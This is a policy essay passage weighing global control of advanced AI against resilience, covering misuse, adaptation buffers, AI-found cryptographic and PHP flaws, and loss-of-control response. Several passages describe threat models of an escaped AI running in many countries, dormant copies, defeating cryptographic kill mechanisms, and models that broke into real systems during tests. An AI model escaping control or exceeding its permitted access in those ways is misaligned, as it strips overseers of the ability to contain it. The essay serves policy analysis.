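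Narayanan and Kapoor also think the harm comes from how people use AI. They accept that its capabilities may increase indefinitely, but argue that a capable system can do catastrophic damage only if it also has power, such as control of a bank's accounts or an electricity grid. Organisations usually give a system important work only after it has done well at less important work. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore concentrate on making sure that people keep this power. Those who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone could keep power from it, so they try to control its goals or stop anyone from building it.

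"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could establish whether it is. The paper compares it with the asteroid YR4, which in early 2025 seemed to have about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements ruled out an impact. But astronomers took the asteroid seriously while the chance was 2 per cent, and they knew that they could measure its path years before any impact. Nobody knows whether research on misalignment will give an answer before companies build the systems that might pose the risk.

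The hacking incidents of 2026 are more direct counterevidence, because the models broke into real systems during tests, when no one had entrusted them with important work. An article in Lawfare argues that some of the most serious future risks might come from companies' internal use of their own models, which rules about public release do not address. A developer that lets a new model write its software and run its experiments gives the model a good deal of power before outsiders have seen it.

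Narayanan and Kapoor are not very worried about races either. Companies in many industries once competed by neglecting safety, until regulators stopped them. Among makers of self-driving cars, the cautious Waymo is ahead, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons, but there was no equivalent race in nuclear power, since the country that runs an unsafe reactor suffers most from an accident. Narayanan and Kapoor are denying that AI is unregulable, and their argument is convincing for most commercial uses. But accidents can cross borders, as the fallout from Chernobyl did. They also exclude military AI from their analysis, and ordinary regulation is least effective against military competition.

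### Jet engines in 1920

LeCun's comparison has some force. Frank Whittle applied for his patent on a jet engine in 1930, and the first jet aircraft flew in 1939. An official writing safety rules for jets in 1920 would have been guessing about a machine that nobody had designed. LeCun has long argued that language models lack the understanding of the physical world that humanlike intelligence requires. If he is right, anyone who tries to ban superintelligence now is also guessing about a machine that nobody has designed.

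Many of the people building these systems think the dangerous ones are much closer. Chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the *Pacing the Frontier* statement in July 2026. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes its claim that leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". These signatories profit when others believe their products are powerful, but they were asking for help in slowing down, which would not obviously increase sales.

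The history of jets also shows how regulators learn from accidents. Two Comets, the first jet airliners in service, broke up in the air in 1954, killing 56 people. Governments grounded the aircraft, investigators traced the crashes to metal fatigue, and engineers changed their designs. Waiting for an accident is reasonable when it will kill dozens of people and others can learn from it, but not when the first serious accident could be irreversible. LeCun's comparison gives no reason to rule that out for AI.

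### Capabilities that soon become cheap

Toner accepts that AI could help terrorists attack power grids or make biological weapons, and that society is not ready for it. But she doubts that keeping capable models away from terrorists indefinitely is the only answer.

Although training the world's best model costs more every year, matching any given level of performance costs less. Ball estimates that the cost of a capability falls about tenfold within a year. If a model able to help a novice make a pathogen costs $100 million to train today, an equally capable one would cost $10 million next year and $10,000 after four years. If the cost halved only every eight months, as Epoch AI's estimate of improvements in training methods implies, it would take almost nine years to fall to $10,000. At either rate, a government that wanted to keep the capability from terrorists would have to regulate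 a few companies at first, and eventually anyone with a good computer. Toner compares this to a world in which bombs need less and less uranium, until inspectors have to scrutinise anyone with a large plot of land because ordinary soil contains traces of it.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had similarly argued that controlling which AI systems people develop and how those systems spread impedes beneficial uses and becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. It therefore urged governments to help society adapt.

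Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its general availability an "adaptation buffer". Suppose a power company needs 24 months to secure its control systems against a new kind of attack, and attackers obtain the necessary AI after 6 months. The company is then exposed for 18 months. Delaying the release of open models by a year would cut this to 6 months, and so would halving the time the work takes. Doing both would eliminate the exposure. Toner therefore considers restriction useful as long as somebody does the work in the meantime. She supports keeping the newest models private for a while, and she wants AI companies to measure how much their models help people make weapons, so that defenders know what to prepare for.

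She also raises the strongest objection to her own proposal. If AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, the buffers may be too short, and in that case, she writes, "I don't particularly like our chances". Such fast progress would be a good reason for a longer delay, but it would not make a permanent restriction easier to enforce, because it would also bring the capability within everyone's reach sooner.

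Her argument applies only to fixed capabilities. Chip controls cannot stop somebody from running eight chips in a basement, but she thinks they could realistically limit how many organisations can train frontier models. She also suggests that location-reporting chips and similar devices might help verify an agreement between the United States and China, though she doubts they would stop terrorists.

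### Policing everyone's computer

Ball doubts that governments could enforce limits on AI without global surveillance of how people use it. In his 2025 paper, he argues that absolute control over all AI development is unachievable and that policy should aim for "a modicum of order". He would let private bodies, authorised and overseen by the government, certify frontier companies that volunteered. Certified companies would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of AI.

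Ball prefers to regulate companies because rules based on a model's characteristics go out of date. The first "reasoning" models owed much of their ability to training that came after the main training run. He says that they were plainly at the frontier but that many of the thresholds governments had proposed would not have covered them.

This is good evidence against trying to control every use of AI. It is weaker evidence against a treaty on frontier development, because Ball points out that only a few firms build the most advanced systems and that regulators can observe them fairly easily. His objection would fully apply to such a treaty only once a small group could train a dangerous system with ordinary equipment.

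Thierer gave an earlier version of the feasibility argument. He called control through a global authority "both unwise and unlikely to work", because many countries would never agree to give up AI while their adversaries were advancing. He also thought it would be disproportionate. He argued that strict controls could block useful inventions, restrict liberty and create hostility between nations, and so might create a greater danger than the one they were meant to prevent. His most alarming example was a proposal by Yudkowsky, which he described as suggesting airstrikes on data centres, "potentially even with nuclear weapons". Yudkowsky had called for a willingness to bomb data centres and to accept some risk of nuclear war, but not for using nuclear weapons on them. Thierer preferred constant communication between governments, professional standards, and agreements among small groups of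 countries.

The diplomacy of September 2026 supports Thierer's prediction, since neither the United States nor China signed the call for an international institution. But a refusal reflects a government's current beliefs, and in an assurance game governments can move from racing to restraint if their expectations change. Thierer also advises the United States to match its adversaries' capabilities. If every government followed that advice, each would give the others a reason to keep racing, and his prediction would be partly self-fulfilling.

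### Resilience against criminals and against machines

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience rather than nonproliferation. Resilience means preventing, absorbing and recovering from harm after a dangerous capability has spread. An AI model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the email will be used to advertise shoes or steal passwords, but email filters and secure browsers can stop the theft whichever model wrote the message. Similarly, a company that screens DNA orders can refuse a terrorist's order whether the terrorist learned biology from a chatbot or at university.

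In an earlier example, AI raised the chance of at least one successful attack from about 8 per cent to over 50 per cent by giving ten times as many people the necessary skill. If better screening and protection cut the share of attempts that succeed from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, the chance would return to about 8 per cent without any restrictions on AI.

Restriction can also create weaknesses. If only a few companies may build powerful models, many services will depend on the same models, and an attacker who finds a flaw in one can exploit it in every service that uses it. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this risk to the computer worms of the 2000s, which spread widely because so many people used Microsoft Windows. Restriction would also make it harder for outside researchers to study the models' dangers.

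The main practical objection to relying on resilience is that governments have not invested enough in it, as Narayanan and Kapoor admit in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). A president can restrict a handful of companies with one order, but resilience requires legislation, money, and cooperation among many agencies, hospitals, schools and utilities. Resilience is therefore also hard to achieve, but partial success is worth more than it is with global control. A hospital that secures its computers is safer even if other hospitals do nothing, whereas a worldwide ban could be useless if one large country ignored it.

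It is less clear that resilience would help if people lost control of a powerful AI system. Toner says her argument does not cover this danger, because humanity has no experience with machines more capable than itself. Narayanan and Kapoor think better cybersecurity and protected infrastructure would also help against misaligned AI. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) examines how far such measures could go, and distinguishes cases where regaining control would be extremely costly from cases where it would be impossible.

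When recovery is possible, governments would first have to contain the AI system by isolating networks or cutting power to data centres. They would then have to remove it before reconnecting anything, since copies might lie dormant on other devices. In the worst cases, containment might mean shutting down power grids and accepting terrible harm. Stocks of food and medicine would reduce that harm, making leaders more willing to act in time.

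A plan for responding is useless when recovery is impossible, so Gruetzemacher would try to make such cases recoverable by building in physical and mathematical limits beforehand. For example, workers could have a manual switch to cut off a data centre's electricity, and robots could contain hardware that rejects any command without the right cryptographic key.

These precautions are sensible, but they cannot do everything that advocates of global control want from it. An escaped system might run in a dozen countries, and a government that cut the power at home would not stop it elsewhere, so Gruetzemacher considers international coordination essential. Defences against criminals also work partly because criminals are few, and most make mistakes and eventually go to prison, but a superintelligence could run many copies of itself and look for a way around each new defence.

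Encouraging open models, one form of resilience, could increase the danger. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that it would spread power and help defenders, but might also make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend proceeding cautiously and being ready to change course. That is reasonable advice for grants or regulations, which a government can withdraw, but nobody can withdraw a model once it is published.

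### Forecasts of slow progress after 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions about the economy have held up well. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson disputed their view of AI's risks but agreed with them about jobs. American growth was average that spring, unemployment was below 5 per cent, and employment was rising even in some occupations that had seemed easy to automate. In November the historian Lee Vinsel wrote in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026) that people were taking up AI "in the most normal way imaginable". Even Rendall and colleagues, who fear a race to superintelligence, note the sceptics' point that brilliant ideas still have to get through procurement and production.

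But slow economic change gives little protection against misuse, and a country with low unemployment can still suffer a devastating attack. In their 2026 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that attackers do not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. The risk of misuse therefore depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability.

Recent evidence casts more doubt on their predictions about what AI can do. In 2025 they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting events such as elections, because chance already limits how well anyone can do. AFP (2026), in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, reported that AI systems had taken the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest that no AI had won before. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared ten professional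 forecasters with the ten best AI systems on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In spring 2025 they had led by 20 points. A tie does not refute the prediction, and if AI stopped improving at this level, that would support the view that chance prevents either group from doing better. The prediction will have failed if AI systems come to outperform the professionals consistently.

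Progress in mathematics has been even faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, reports that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

Proofs are unusual because a computer can check them. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) now expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they see a widening gap between its performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. This is useful evidence that AI research had not been fully automated, but weaker evidence that full automation is far off, because much AI research does have checkable results.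 An engineer can measure whether a new training method reaches the same performance with less computation, so AI could speed up its own development considerably before it could write a good paper.

The critics have adjusted their claims accordingly. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says the framework of normal technology is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement. Narayanan takes this possibility seriously but is not very worried about it. With that condition, the framework no longer rules out the danger that advocates of control fear most.

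Even forecasters who expect slower progress now give that danger a substantial probability. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) describes a discussion between Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo. Erdil, the more sceptical of the two, defines an intelligence explosion as rapid progress to AI more competent than any human expert, and puts the chance of one before 2029 at around 20 per cent. Kokotajlo puts it above 50 per cent. If such an explosion had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, Erdil's figure would imply a 2 per cent risk and Kokotajlo's more than 5 per cent. Both risks would be unacceptable in almost any other industry, and both men agree that the world needs a plan in either case.

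### Weaknesses in cryptography

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) says that each made its discovery while testing unreleased models, and that they told the US government first. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (The Record, 2026) reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, and that it concerned algorithms now in use.

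Two companies made such discoveries separately, which supports the critics' view that secrecy cannot last. The support is stronger if they found the same weaknesses. If half of one company's discoveries were also on the other's list, a third searcher of similar ability would have a roughly even chance of finding any given weakness. Secrecy would then protect the public only until another laboratory caught up, which Narayanan and Kapoor expect to take months. If the lists hardly overlapped, each secret might last longer, but many more undiscovered weaknesses would probably remain.

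The companies combined the two policies. For nonproliferation, they restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. For resilience, they brought forward their own switch to the newer standards to the first half of 2027. This is how Toner's adaptation buffer should work, because secrecy gives companies time to switch, after which the secret is less dangerous. A company can start protecting its own systems without waiting for a treaty. But the new standards cannot protect messages that somebody has already copied, so if the weaknesses eventually allow people to read encrypted data, spies may be able to read old messages they have stored.

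Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026) relays a report that the National Security Agency asked for a pause, with further work limited to a small team. The companies' statement did not announce a pause. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026) argued for careful disclosure but against slowing research, since nobody can assume that discoveries will stay in one country or a few laboratories. A pause at two American companies would not bind anyone else, and a worldwide pause would require checking how mathematicians everywhere use their computers.

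The case also weakens one of the defences against losing control of AI. Hardware that obeys only commands with the right cryptographic key is no safer than the cryptography, and AI has now found weaknesses in algorithms that experts trusted. Designers can use the newer standards, but they can no longer assume that a more capable AI than today's could not break them.

### The race to patch PHP

Software flaws are a more ordinary test of resilience. On 21 October 2026 the maintainers of PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70 per cent of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that security researchers had found the flaws through audits with OpenAI and Google models. News of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit them before they were fixed. *PHP2Shell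 postmortem* (TechTarget, 2026) describes how the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

By 26 October, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, according to *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (SC Media UK, 2026). Nobody had reported large-scale attacks. The break-ins show that somebody had a working attack within five days of the fixes. Since the flaws could be exploited, patching and the temporary restrictions probably help explain the absence of mass attacks, although some attackers may have kept quiet.

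This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that defenders can benefit from the same tools as attackers. They point out that automated programs have for years found flaws faster than any person could, and that these programs became a standard part of defence even though anyone could download them. If governments had kept capable models from the researchers, the flaws might have stayed unfixed until an attacker found them.

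But PHP was a favourable case because a small group of maintainers could write the fix and website owners could install it over the internet within hours. If even a tenth of those sites had not installed it, 7 per cent of all websites would have remained open to attack. Controllers in power stations and hospital equipment can take far longer to replace, and vaccines have to be manufactured and physically delivered.

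Hasty repairs can also cause damage. *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that people blamed some of November's outages on the need to patch systems quickly. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the US director of national intelligence gave this explanation for an outage at the National Security Agency. Such failures are a drawback of resilience, and they will become more common if AI keeps finding flaws faster than organisations can test the repairs.

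### Doubting the danger and doubting the remedy

People may oppose a worldwide ban because they think the danger is overstated, or because they think a ban does not follow from the danger. New evidence should affect these two groups differently. If a company automated AI research next year, LeCun's comparison with 1920 would look badly wrong, and Narayanan has already said that his framework might no longer apply. Toner's objection would still hold, because a greater danger would not make it easier to keep a cheap capability off people's computers.

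Critics of global control need to offer an alternative unless they think AI is fairly safe. For misuse, they have offered a good alternative, although governments have yet to fund much of it. They have much less to offer against a developer losing control of a superintelligence, because recovery might be impossible and measures such as better email filters would not help.

A critic of global control can easily switch between two objections, answering evidence of danger by saying that control would never work, and answering a workable inspection plan by saying that the danger is speculative. Both objections can be correct, but they have to be correct about the same system. An old model on a terrorist's laptop may be dangerous, and inspectors have little hope of finding it. Inspectors could find a huge training run, so the argument there is mostly about how dangerous the resulting model would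 be. A person could therefore oppose any attempt to recall published models and still support a treaty that limits the largest training runs.
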